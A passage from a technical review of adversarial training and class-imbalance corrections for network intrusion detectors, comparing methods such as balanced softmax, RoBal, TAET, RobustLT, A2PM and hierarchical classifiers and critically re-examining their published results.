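| Ordinary | Equal | 99.7% | 58.6% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | Equal | 97.7% | 93.3% | 2.3% |

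Neither adversarial training nor class weighting is enough by itself here. Adversarial training without class weights raises detection of adversarially perturbed attacks by six points but lowers detection of unperturbed attacks by 55. When the classes are weighted equally, it produces a 35-point gain on perturbed attacks and a two-point reduction on unperturbed ones.

Part of that gain comes from additional false alarms. If both detectors flag 1% of benign flows, the ordinarily trained detector catches 99.9% of unperturbed attacks and 74% of perturbed ones, while the adversarially trained detector catches 95% and 88%. The remaining 14-point gain on perturbed attacks comes from the choice of features, and an operator cannot reproduce it by moving the alarm threshold.

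### Class-size corrections in image recognition

Research on combining adversarial training with corrections for imbalance comes mainly from image recognition. The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class usually has 5,000 training images and the smallest has 100. The test set normally has classes of equal size, so accuracy is the same as average class recall. The usual perturbation budget is 8/255.

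Wu and colleagues added existing corrections to adversarial training and compared the results with their own method, RoBal. The table shows some of the accuracies on unperturbed images and under PGD and AutoAttack.

| Correction | Unperturbed | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 62.3% | 29.3% | 28.2% |
| Resampling | 58.6% | 25.1% | 24.3% |
| Class weights | 64.3% | 34.5% | 29.0% |
| Focal loss | 62.1% | 30.7% | 28.1% |
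| Balanced softmax | 74.5% | 32.5% | 30.6% |
| Rescaled classifier weights | 73.8% | 39.1% | 28.2% |
| RoBal | 74.5% | 33.9% | 32.0% |

Resampling made every score worse, and focal loss changed little. Balanced softmax was the best single correction under AutoAttack. It multiplies each class's term in the softmax by the number of training examples *n*<sub>k</sub> in that class:

$$p_y = \frac{n_y \, e^{z_y}}{\sum_k n_k \, e^{z_k}}$$

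The training loss is −ln *p*<sub>y</sub>, computed on the perturbed example. Suppose benign flows outnumber web attacks 1,000 to 1 and the model gives a web attack equal logits for both classes. Then *p*<sub>y</sub> is 1/1,001, and the loss stays high until the web-attack logit leads by about 6.9. In use, the detector compares the logits without the class sizes. The logits don't need to include the class ratio because the factor *n*<sub>k</sub> accounted for it during training.

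Balanced softmax raised accuracy by 12.1 points on unperturbed images but by only 2.4 under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues got almost the same gains by correcting the logits after training. Many of the images that became correctly classified probably lie close to a decision boundary, like the attacks newly detected after oversampling.

Rescaling the classifier weights seems to add almost ten points of accuracy under PGD, but the gain disappears under AutoAttack. The method divides each class's weights by a power of the class size, which changes the scale of the logits. If the logits become very large, the softmax probability of the true class is so close to one that PGD's gradient rounds to zero. If they become very small, the probabilities are nearly equal and PGD follows almost the same average direction at every step, regardless of which class is closest. Wu and colleagues found that multiplying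 all logits by a constant can raise accuracy under PGD, even though it does not change the predicted labels. A study that tests a correction for imbalance only with FGSM or PGD may therefore report robustness that the model lacks.

RoBal combines balanced softmax with three other changes. It divides the feature vector and each class's weight vector by their lengths, so the logits depend only on the angle between them. It also requires larger margins in the training loss and penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and its perturbed copy.

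These additions may not be necessary. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) added RoBal's components one at a time to a smaller network. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 26.8% with plain adversarial training and 29.5% with either balanced softmax alone or complete RoBal. RoBal took almost twice as long per epoch and needed 82% more memory. Using angles instead of ordinary logits raised accuracy under PGD by 2.8 points but lowered it under AutoAttack by one point, which is another sign of weakened gradients.

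### Overfitting to perturbed examples

In adversarial training, accuracy on perturbed test images (robust accuracy) often peaks and then falls as training continues, which is known as robust overfitting. Yue and colleagues found that when they trained RoBal on the schedule described in its paper, robust accuracy declined after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. RoBal had appeared to avoid this problem, but its published code used a different schedule. The code cut the learning rate to about 10<sup>−26</sup> by the last pass, so the network had practically stopped changing.

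They then tried data augmentation, which changes training images in ways that preserve their labels, such as rotating them or adjusting the colours. With a large network, balanced softmax and augmentation reached 37.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 30.49% for RoBal. About 2.3 points of this 6.66-point gain came from balanced softmax and 4.4 from augmentation. The advantage over RoBal may be smaller, because Wu and colleagues reported 32.04% for RoBal with the same type of network and ratio.

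Augmentation seems to work because of its variety. Yue and colleagues tested RandAugment, which chooses randomly from 14 kinds of change. Only contrast adjustment improved robustness when used alone, and some of the others reduced it. Yet adding three of the harmful changes to the other eleven raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.1% to 34.2%. Augmentation also helped at every imbalance ratio they tested from 10 to 100, by 1.0 to 2.5 points.

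### Learning from a balanced teacher

Cho and colleagues argue that balanced softmax still leaves the rarest classes too weak, so they add a second network as a teacher. They train the teacher adversarially for 30 epochs on a balanced dataset, which they build by repeating images from small classes and dropping some from large ones. Each class in this dataset is half the size of the largest original class, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10-LT.

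The final network, the student, then trains on the original unequal data for 100 passes. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BSL}\left(f(x'), y\right) + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{KD}\left(f(x'), f_B(x)\right)$$

The first term is the balanced softmax loss on the perturbed image *x*′. The second measures the distance between the student's output for *x*′ and the balanced teacher *f*<sub>B</sub>'s output for the unperturbed image *x*, and α sets the weight of this term. The student therefore trains on all the images from the large classes while learning to match a teacher whose training did not favour them.

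The table gives accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10-LT. For each network, the best checkpoint is the saved version with the highest overall accuracy under PGD.

| Method | All classes, best checkpoint | Rarest class, best checkpoint | Rarest class, end of training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain adversarial training | 29.3% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Balanced softmax | 35.9% | 22.0% | 8.7% |
| RoBal | 35.3% | 33.1% | 15.9% |
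| Balanced teacher | 38.9% | 36.9% | 36.2% |

Plain adversarial training reaches an overall accuracy of 29% but fails almost completely on the rarest class. The 20.3-point improvement that Cho and colleagues highlight for this class compares the final networks. At the best checkpoints, the advantage over RoBal is only 3.8 points, so the teacher mainly helps by preventing the loss of robustness late in training. RoBal and balanced softmax lost more than half of their robust accuracy on the rarest class during that time.

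Another experiment used CIFAR-100-LT, which has 100 classes, with an imbalance ratio of 10. The teacher alone was less accurate overall under PGD than networks trained with balanced softmax (14.9% against 18.0%), but more accurate on the ten rarest classes (14.1% against 12.4%). The student was more accurate than either, with 22.4% overall and 17.9% on the ten rarest classes. Five repetitions gave nearly identical results.

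The benefit shrinks when there are very few examples. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the ten rarest classes of CIFAR-100-LT have about 10 to 14 training images each. The student's accuracy on these classes under PGD attack was 5.2%, compared with 4.2% for balanced softmax. The teacher has the same few images as the student, and repeating them adds no information.

### Adjusting the loss or the budget by class

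Class size is not the only way to decide which classes need help. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, use each class's current loss instead. Their method, two-stage adversarial equalisation training, starts with 40 passes of ordinary training on unperturbed images and then switches to adversarial training. Its loss in the second stage has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \, \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \mathcal{L}_c \; + \; \beta \, \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \left(\mathcal{L}_c - \overline{\mathcal{L}}\right)^2 + \; \gamma \sum_c \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_c}{\sum_j \mathcal{L}_j}\right)^2$$

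*C* is the number of classes, ℒ<sub>c</sub> is the average loss of class *c*, and the bar marks the mean over classes. The first part gives every class equal weight. The second penalises differences between class losses, and the third is smallest when all classes have the same loss. The paper describes the third part as emphasising rare classes, but that part contains no class sizes, so it would emphasise a large, difficult class just as much.

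On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 10, TAET's average class recall under AutoAttack was 30.6%, compared with 25.3% for balanced softmax without augmentation. The percentages reported for individual classes are consistent with a test set as unequal as the training data, so the rarest class, trucks, has only 100 test images. Under PGD, TAET classified 27 of them correctly and balanced softmax classified 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain for ships, from 28 to 47 of 129 images, is more convincing.

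The balanced softmax baseline may also have been weak. At a ratio of 50, it scored 19.8% and TAET scored 25.3%, but Yue and colleagues had reported 27.0% for balanced softmax with the same type of network at the end of training. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images with naturally unequal classes, TAET's advantage under AutoAttack was only 0.7 points.

RobustLT, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, changes the training budget instead of the loss. Perturbing a class more strongly makes the network keep the boundary further away from it. If *K*<sub>y</sub> is the size of the largest class divided by that of class *y*, the budget for class *y* is

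$$\epsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon + \alpha \, \frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\sum_k \pi_k \sqrt{\ln K_k}} \, \epsilon$$

The average budget over the training data stays at ε. With α = 0.5 and a ratio of 50, the largest class in CIFAR-10-LT trains with half the usual budget and the smallest with about twice the usual budget. RobustLT also raises the budgets gradually from zero at the start of training so that the perturbed examples do not change too abruptly between rounds.

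The square root comes from a proof for two Gaussian classes, where suitable budgets cancel the effect of the class ratio. This works only if the classes are far enough apart. In the one-feature example, if benign flows are left unperturbed and attacks are perturbed by *b*, the threshold returns to 2 when

$$b\,(4-b) = 2 \ln r$$

At a ratio of 5, *b* is 1.12. The left-hand side never exceeds 4, so the equation has no solution once the ratio exceeds 7.4. For a solution to exist at 1,000 to 1, the classes would have to be at least 7.4 standard deviations apart instead of 4.

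Zhang and colleagues added RobustLT to several existing methods. The table shows accuracy under PGD on the 80 rarest classes of CIFAR-100-LT, averaged over three versions of the dataset. DAFA is an alternative to RobustLT, designed to reduce differences in robustness between classes of equal size.

| Base method | Alone | With DAFA | With RobustLT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain adversarial training | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
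| Balanced softmax and augmentation | 18.8% | 22.1% | 23.3% |
| TAET | 13.2% | 16.5% | 18.0% |

RobustLT improved all three methods, but DAFA's gains were about two thirds to three quarters as large. Much of the improvement may therefore have little to do with class size. TAET alone did no better than plain adversarial training here, which adds to the doubt about its original results.

### Unequal robustness with equal class sizes

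In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found large differences in robustness between classes with equal numbers of training images. In CIFAR-10, cats were much more vulnerable to adversarial perturbation than other classes. Adversarial training generally widened the differences in accuracy between classes, on both perturbed and unperturbed images.

Benz and colleagues found that the same classes tended to be weak whichever type of network they trained. The cosine similarity between different networks' patterns of class accuracies, which equals 1 for identical patterns, was above 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the strength of regularisation made even less difference. They conclude that the cause lies in the data, and suggest that a class is weak when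 another class has very similar features, as with cats and dogs, which are often mistaken for each other.

This pattern can persist when class sizes are unequal. In Yue and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10-LT, cats remained the least robust class, although they had roughly 14 times as many training images as trucks.

The Gaussian example shows why more data does not always help. Suppose attacks differ from benign traffic only in the 40 weak features, by 0.6 standard deviations in each. With equal classes and unlimited data, an ordinary detector catches 97% of unperturbed attacks. An attacker who shifts every feature 0.5 standard deviations toward the benign mean leaves a difference of only 0.1 in each. A detector that flags 1% of benign flows can then catch at most 4.5% of these attacks, however many attacks it trained on.

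A web attack that differs from ordinary browsing only in many small ways could be in this position. The defender would need a feature that the attacker cannot easily change, because more examples, larger class weights and balanced softmax would not solve the problem.

### From images to flows

The original tests of all five methods for long-tailed data discussed here used images, so they do not show whether the methods work on network flows. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* reports consistent detection for most attack classes, but these may not include the rarest.

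An intrusion detector needs protection against fewer kinds of perturbation than an image classifier, because attackers disguise attacks as benign traffic and have little reason to do the opposite. In the one-feature example with a 1,000 to 1 imbalance, perturbing only the attacks during training gives a threshold of 3.72, almost the same as with ordinary training. The rare class then avoids the extra loss from adversarial training but is still harmed by the original imbalance.

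Imbalance is also far greater in flow data than in these image experiments, where ratios range from 5 to 100. In the Gaussian example, adversarial training without class weights lowers detection under attack by 12 points at a ratio of 50 and by 20 points at a ratio of 1,000.

Such ratios also cause practical problems. Only about one in nine random batches of 128 flows from Zaro's benign traffic and web attacks would contain a web attack. In the other batches, TAET could not compute an average for the web attack class unless training sampled flows by class. The balanced teacher would train on about 40,000 flows per class, repeating each of the 72 web attacks about 556 times.

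With only these two classes, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, RobustLT's formula would give web attacks a budget of about 28 standard deviations, because they are so few that even an enormous budget barely affects the average. Adding four attack classes of 10,000 flows each would reduce the budget to about 0.16 standard deviations. A method that gives sensible budgets for ten image classes can therefore fail badly on a detector with one dominant class.

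Plain PGD would train a detector on impossible flows, whereas small changes to an image's pixels still leave a possible image. At ε = 0.05, for example, PGD could give a three-packet flow in Zaro's data 3.4 packets, although packet counts must be whole numbers and no other whole number is within reach. Applying the corrections from Zaro's evasion tests after each PGD step would reduce this problem.

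Data augmentation, which contributed most of the improvement over RoBal, has no obvious equivalent for network flows. Rotating an image of a cat doesn't change its label, but randomly changing an attack flow's features may produce something that is no longer an attack. Replaying recorded attacks with different delays or packet sizes would be safer, because a researcher could check that each attack still worked before computing its features.

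Decision trees need a different procedure because they have no gradient for PGD to follow and a random forest has no logits for balanced softmax to adjust. Class weights work with trees, and a search like Zaro's could supply the perturbed flows. That search tries two values for each of 42 features in each of two passes, so it takes 168 predictions per flow, or about 20 million to perturb his whole training set of about 121,000 flows once. The forest would need new perturbed flows whenever it was retrained. Zaro's trees already detected more than 99% of perturbed attacks at ε = 0.2, so adversarial training might bring little benefit within that limit.

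A useful experiment on neural networks would train the same detector with and without adversarial training, and with and without balanced softmax. It would test all four versions under the conditions already described for synthetic attacks and report results for each attack class separately. It should compare the final networks as well as the best checkpoints. A defender choosing a checkpoint by overall accuracy could easily miss a decline in web-attack detection, and a validation set with a fifth of Zaro's 72 training attacks would contain only 14.

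## Attacks, training and detectors built for each class

The training methods described so far perturb every attack class by the same rule, or at most adjust the budget to the size of the class. But different changes break different attacks. Doubling the gaps between packets weakens a flood, which needs volume, but only delays password guessing. It can stop a slow attack, which has to send packets often enough to keep its connections open. If the gaps grow from 20 to 40 seconds, a server with a 30-second timeout will close the connection.

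A test that counts all three as successful evasions includes attacks that no longer do any harm. Training on such flows can also make a detector flag harmless traffic.

### Valid and coherent changes

Vitorino (2023), in *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection*, requires a perturbed flow to be both valid and coherent. A valid flow follows the rules of network traffic, and a coherent flow still does what its attack class is meant to do. His example is Slowloris, a slow attack, used against a web server that closes connections after 30 seconds of inactivity. All three of the changed flows below might evade a detector, but only one is still an attack.

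| Flow | Shortest gap | Longest gap | Valid | Coherent |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Original | 20 s | 30 s | Yes | Yes |
| First change | 22 s | 28 s | Yes | Yes |
| Second change | 18 s | 32 s | Yes | No, the server closes the connection |
| Third change | 26 s | 24 s | No, the shortest gap exceeds the longest | – |

The limits for a short flood are different. Its shortest gap must not become so long that the server can keep up, and Vitorino sets the limit at the highest value recorded for that class. In the objective for adversarial training, each class *y* then has its own set of permitted flows, $\mathcal{S}_y(x)$, in place of a common budget:

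$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}_y(x)} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x', y)$$

Finding this set is difficult. An expert could write it down for each attack, or a program could estimate it from recorded flows.

### Learning the limits from recorded flows

*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) introduced a program of this kind, the Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM). It learns a separate sequence of patterns for each attack class and leaves benign flows unchanged.

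An interval pattern handles numerical features. It records the lowest value *m* and the highest value *M* of each feature within the class. In the experiments, it changed each feature with a probability of 0.6, drawing a random number *u* between 0.1 and 0.3 and moving the value up or down by that share of the interval:

$$x' = x \pm u\,(M - m)$$

If the result falls outside the interval, the pattern moves it to the nearest endpoint. A combination pattern handles categorical features, such as connection flags, by replacing the flow's values with another combination that occurs in the same class. The port and protocol stay fixed.

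To test a detector, A2PM repeats these changes, up to 50 times in this study, until the detector mislabels the flow. It requires knowledge of the features, but the only information it uses from the detector is the predicted labels. For training, it makes a single change to a copy of each attack flow, which doubles the number of attack flows. Unlike PGD, this training step does not use the detector, so it works equally well for random forests. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) uses the same procedure, with one changed copy per malicious flow and test attacks aimed at the benign class.

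A2PM avoids some obvious errors that an image-based method makes. When Vitorino and colleagues applied the image-based method to a Slowloris flow, it gave the flow two destination ports at once and a flag that ends the connection. For the same flow, A2PM kept the port and flags and changed mainly the timing.

However, the flow that A2PM produced is also invalid. The original flow lasted 109 seconds at 0.0825 packets per second, which makes nine packets, and its mean gap of 13.6 seconds between packets gives the same count. The changed flow lasted 119 seconds at 0.0429 packets per second, which makes about five packets, but its mean gap of 19.4 seconds gives about seven. The interval pattern changes each numerical feature separately, so it can break the arithmetic rules that Zaro checked.

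The recorded limits also reflect what an attack did in the training data, which may differ from what it could do. Vitorino acknowledges that A2PM cannot generate realistic flows if its initial data are unrepresentative. For example, if every recorded password-guessing program sends a packet about every 50 milliseconds, A2PM would not try gaps of 500 milliseconds, although the attack would still work at that pace.

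### Training results and the rarest classes

In the 2022 experiments, a neural network and a random forest learned to separate benign traffic from seven attack classes in the public CIC-IDS2017 files. Both were more than 99% accurate before the attack. When A2PM targeted the benign class, the first round of changes lowered the network's accuracy by about 15% and the forest's by about 33%, and after 50 rounds both accuracies were very low. The forest trained on A2PM's changed copies stayed at 99.91% accuracy throughout.

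In *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023) repeated the experiment with tree-based detectors on two datasets from internet-connected devices. On Bot-IoT, attacks meant to cause any misclassification reduced a random forest's accuracy to about 65%, while attacks aimed at the benign class reduced it only to 87.5%. With adversarial training, the forest kept its original accuracy of 99.98%.

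None of these works reports robustness separately for each attack class, and the overall figures barely depend on the rarest ones. The accuracy covers only attack flows, and 87% of those in CIC-IDS2017 come from a single flooding tool, Hulk. An accuracy of 99.91% means about 72 mislabelled flows in a test set of roughly 79,700 attacks. Only three of those attacks are Heartbleed flows, so the forest could have missed all of them. On Bot-IoT, 99.98% means about 40 mislabelled flows, which is more than the 24 test flows from Theft, the rarest class.

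A rare class may also have too few flows for A2PM to learn its limits. Suppose a class has *n* training flows. A new flow from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places when all the flows are ranked by one feature. It falls outside the recorded interval if it comes first or last, so the probability that it falls inside is

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The table gives this probability for one feature and for ten independent features together.

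| Class | Training flows | Inside the interval, one feature | Inside all ten intervals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heartbleed, CIC-IDS2017 | 8 | 78% | 8% |
| Theft, Bot-IoT | 55 | 96% | 70% |
| Web attacks, Zaro's training sets | 72 | 97% | 76% |
| Slowhttptest, CIC-IDS2017 | 3,849 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Limits learned from eight flows would exclude more than nine in ten genuine attacks. Real features are correlated, so the true figure is probably lower, but eight flows are clearly too few. A few dozen may be enough for a rough pattern if they come from independent runs of the attack.

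Narrow intervals also make the test easier, so Heartbleed can look robust simply because its flows were barely changed. A2PM learns the limits for its test attacks from the test set, which has three Heartbleed flows. If a feature is normally distributed, three flows span about 1.7 standard deviations on average, while Hulk's 69,000 test flows span about 8.6. Each change is a share of that span, so A2PM moves a Hulk flow about five times as far as a Heartbleed flow.

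The published scores contain a hint of this. Attacks aimed at any wrong label lowered accuracy by about 99% but macro-F1 by only about 79%. If macro-F1 was near 99% before the attack, about 20 points remained. Benign traffic is one of eight classes and can account for at most 12.5 of those points, so at least one small attack class must have kept a fairly good score.

It is also unclear how well the training would protect against another attack. The training copies and the test attacks are both random moves within a class's recorded intervals, although A2PM learned the intervals for each from separate data. Harder tests would include a gradient-based attack on the neural network, restricted to the same intervals, and Zaro's exact search on the trees. The reported accuracy leaves out benign flows, so it does not show whether the training caused more false alarms.

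### A hierarchy of classifiers

A defender can split the classification into smaller decisions instead of changing the training flows. In *Defending against adversarial machine learning attacks using hierarchical learning*, McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues (2023) attacked an ordinary multi-class neural network and then compared it with a two-level hierarchy.

They used Engelen and colleagues' corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, with the "attempted" attacks as separate classes, for a total of 25. They resampled every class to 300 flows before dividing the data into training and test sets. This turned the 11 Heartbleed flows into 300, so nearly every Heartbleed flow in the test set must have a copy or near-copy in the training set.

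McCarthy and colleagues used a transfer attack. They trained a substitute network and used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which finds the few features that most influence the output. They limited the attack to a small change in one feature, with the benign class as the target. They called the resulting flows functionality-preserving because the features stayed within the range of the original data. But this range covers all classes together, so a flood slowed to the pace of ordinary browsing would pass the check. They produced no packets, and they say future work should add logical and mathematical constraints.

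They report that 90.25% of these flows evaded detection. The table behind this figure counts flows that were no longer classified correctly, so some may have been classified as another attack and still raised an alarm. The rate is 100% for 18 of the 24 attack classes but only 6% for attempted password guessing on a file server. Class ratios cannot explain the difference, because every class had the same size after resampling.

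The attack's success rate appears to include flows that the classifier had already misclassified. The table lists 90 Slowloris flows with a success rate of 100%. The classifier's results before the attack give Slowloris a precision of 6% and a recall of 100%, apparently based on five flows. These counts agree only if the precision and recall columns are swapped, in which case the classifier recognised just five of the 90 Slowloris flows before the attack.

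The hierarchical defence works in these steps:

1. Sort the 25 classes into a few groups. McCarthy and colleagues tried seven groupings. Two came from people, one based on the structure of the dataset and one on the researchers' own knowledge. The other five came from clustering algorithms, which sorted the flows into clusters and assigned each class to the cluster that held most of its flows.
2. Train one network to choose the group.
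3. Train another network for each group, to choose among the classes in that group.
4. Give each new flow to the first network, then to the network for the group it chose.

McCarthy and colleagues expected a hierarchy of networks to be harder to fool because each network has fewer classes to distinguish. Under attack, the average F1 was 0.33 for the ordinary network and 0.61 for the hierarchies. All seven groupings of the classes improved the score, although one clustering method, which put most classes into one large group, gained little. Scores on unperturbed flows also rose slightly.

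Part of the improvement may come from the metric. The hierarchies are scored with hierarchical F1, which in its usual form gives half credit for a wrong class in the right group. A detector that labels 33% of flows correctly and puts another 56% in the right group would score 0.61, so the score could rise from 0.33 to 0.61 without any more flows being labelled correctly.

The ordinary network's baseline macro-F1 of 0.33 also does not match the 90.25% figure. If only the flows listed as correct in that table kept their labels, macro-F1 could be at most 0.14, even with perfect scores for benign traffic, so the 0.33 must come from different predictions. Perhaps the 90.25% describes the substitute network, on which the attack should work best, and the 0.33 describes the network that received the transferred flows.

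In either case, the attack targeted an ordinary network and was not adapted to the hierarchy. These perturbations transferred less well to a hierarchy, but an attacker who trains a hierarchical substitute might do better. The results also provide little evidence about rare classes, because resampling removed the imbalance and the paper gives no results by class for the hierarchies under attack.

### Errors at the first stage

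McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that a flow sent to the wrong group cannot return to the right one. Recall for a class is therefore the share of its flows that the first stage sends to the right group, multiplied by the share of those that the second stage labels correctly. If the first stage sends 80% of perturbed web attacks to the web-attack group and the second stage labels 95% of those correctly, recall is 76%. Even a perfect second stage could not raise it above 80%.

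The outcome for the other 20% depends on the grouping. If they land in a group that contains only attacks, they still raise an alarm, but under the wrong attack name. If benign traffic has its own group, the detector misses every web attack sent there. A clustering algorithm may also put benign traffic in the same group as some attacks, in which case the first stage can send those attacks to the correct group and the second stage can still label them benign.

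The first stage can detect a rare class poorly even if its group is well balanced, because merging the class with other attacks still leaves it rare relative to benign traffic.

### One model, two stages or a detector for each class

A single multi-class model is the simplest design. A rare class can benefit from features learned on larger classes, which may help when two attacks resemble each other. The model is biased toward the more common benign class unless training corrects for the imbalance. All false alarms come from one decision, so an operator can control them with one threshold on the combined attack probability. To evade detection, an attacker has to raise the benign score above the score of every attack class or, if the operator uses a threshold, push the combined attack probability below it.

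A two-stage detector first separates benign traffic from attacks and then names the attack. The second stage trains without benign flows, which makes rare attacks easier to name. In the cleaned CIC-IDS2017 data, the largest class in the second stage would outnumber web attacks by about 1,650 to 1, compared with 13,800 to 1 if benign traffic were included. Removing benign flows from the second stage doesn't improve detection, which depends entirely on the first stage. False alarms also come only from the first stage, and an attacker can avoid an alarm just by getting that stage to classify the attack as benign.

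The second stage could also label flows benign. If the first stage flags 5% of benign flows and the second clears four fifths of them, the false-alarm rate falls to 1%. But both stages must then recognise an attack, so the attacker can target whichever is easier to fool.

A separate detector for each class can have its own features, weights and threshold, and can train on changes that are feasible for its own attack. This is the most direct way to use class-specific limits like those of A2PM, but it adds no examples. A web-attack detector trained against everything else in Zaro's data would have 72 web attacks and 120,754 other flows, a ratio of about 1,680 to 1, compared with 1,100 to 1 against benign traffic alone.

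False alarms add up across detectors. If each of ten detectors flags 1% of benign flows and their errors are independent, the share of benign flows flagged by at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

If the detectors' errors were independent, about 3,800 of Zaro's 40,000 benign test flows would trigger an alarm instead of 400. The combined false alarm rate would be 10% if the detectors never flagged the same flow and 1% if they always did. To keep it at 1% with independent errors, each detector could flag only about 0.1% of benign flows.

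Stricter thresholds make evasion easier. In the earlier example with one feature, lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces detection from 95% to 82%. If the attacker shifts the feature 0.5 standard deviations towards benign traffic, the same change in threshold reduces detection from 88% to 66%. To make up for the stricter threshold, a specialist detector would have to separate its attack from benign traffic by about 4.8 standard deviations instead of 4.

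A single model also has this problem, because its false alarms are shared among all ten attack classes. Training determines how they are divided, usually in favour of the large classes, whereas separate detectors let the operator choose. In this example, allowing the web-attack detector to flag 0.5% of benign flows and each of the other nine about 0.06% raises detection of shifted web attacks from 66% to 82%, but lowers detection of the other classes to about 60%. The operator needs only benign traffic to set these thresholds, so this works even when web attacks are scarce.

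An attacker facing ten detectors has to get past the one built for the attack without setting off any of the others. The other detectors help the defender when a change makes a web attack look like password guessing, because the password-guessing detector may raise the alarm. They help much less when the change makes the attack look like ordinary browsing, because all ten scores are likely to fall.

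McCarthy and colleagues also point out that independent detectors may contradict each other, with one rejecting "denial of service" while another accepts one of its subtypes. If two detectors flag the same flow, comparing their scores is a reliable way to name the attack only if both have been calibrated on the same scale. McCarthy and colleagues tested hierarchies with one classifier per group, so their results do not show how separate detectors for each class would perform.

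### Recent work

It is unclear whether any study from 2025 or 2026 has trained a detector separately for a rare attack class and then tested that class under evasion. Two studies from 2026 each contain part of such a test.

Alatawi retrained the 15 detectors on ordinary and perturbed flows with three labels: normal, attack and adversarial. The average share of perturbed attacks labelled benign fell from 0.56 to 0.25. (The paper calls this a 44.46% reduction, but it is about 55%, and 44.46% seems to be the share that remained.) Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.79 to 0.82, and the benefit varied between attack methods. The adversarial label marks perturbed attacks, but no label distinguishes one kind of attack from another, so there are still no separate results for the rare categories.

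Raj and colleagues report results for the rare classes separately, but each of their detectors is a single model for all 12 classes. They also applied the same perturbation budgets to floods, scans and password guessing.
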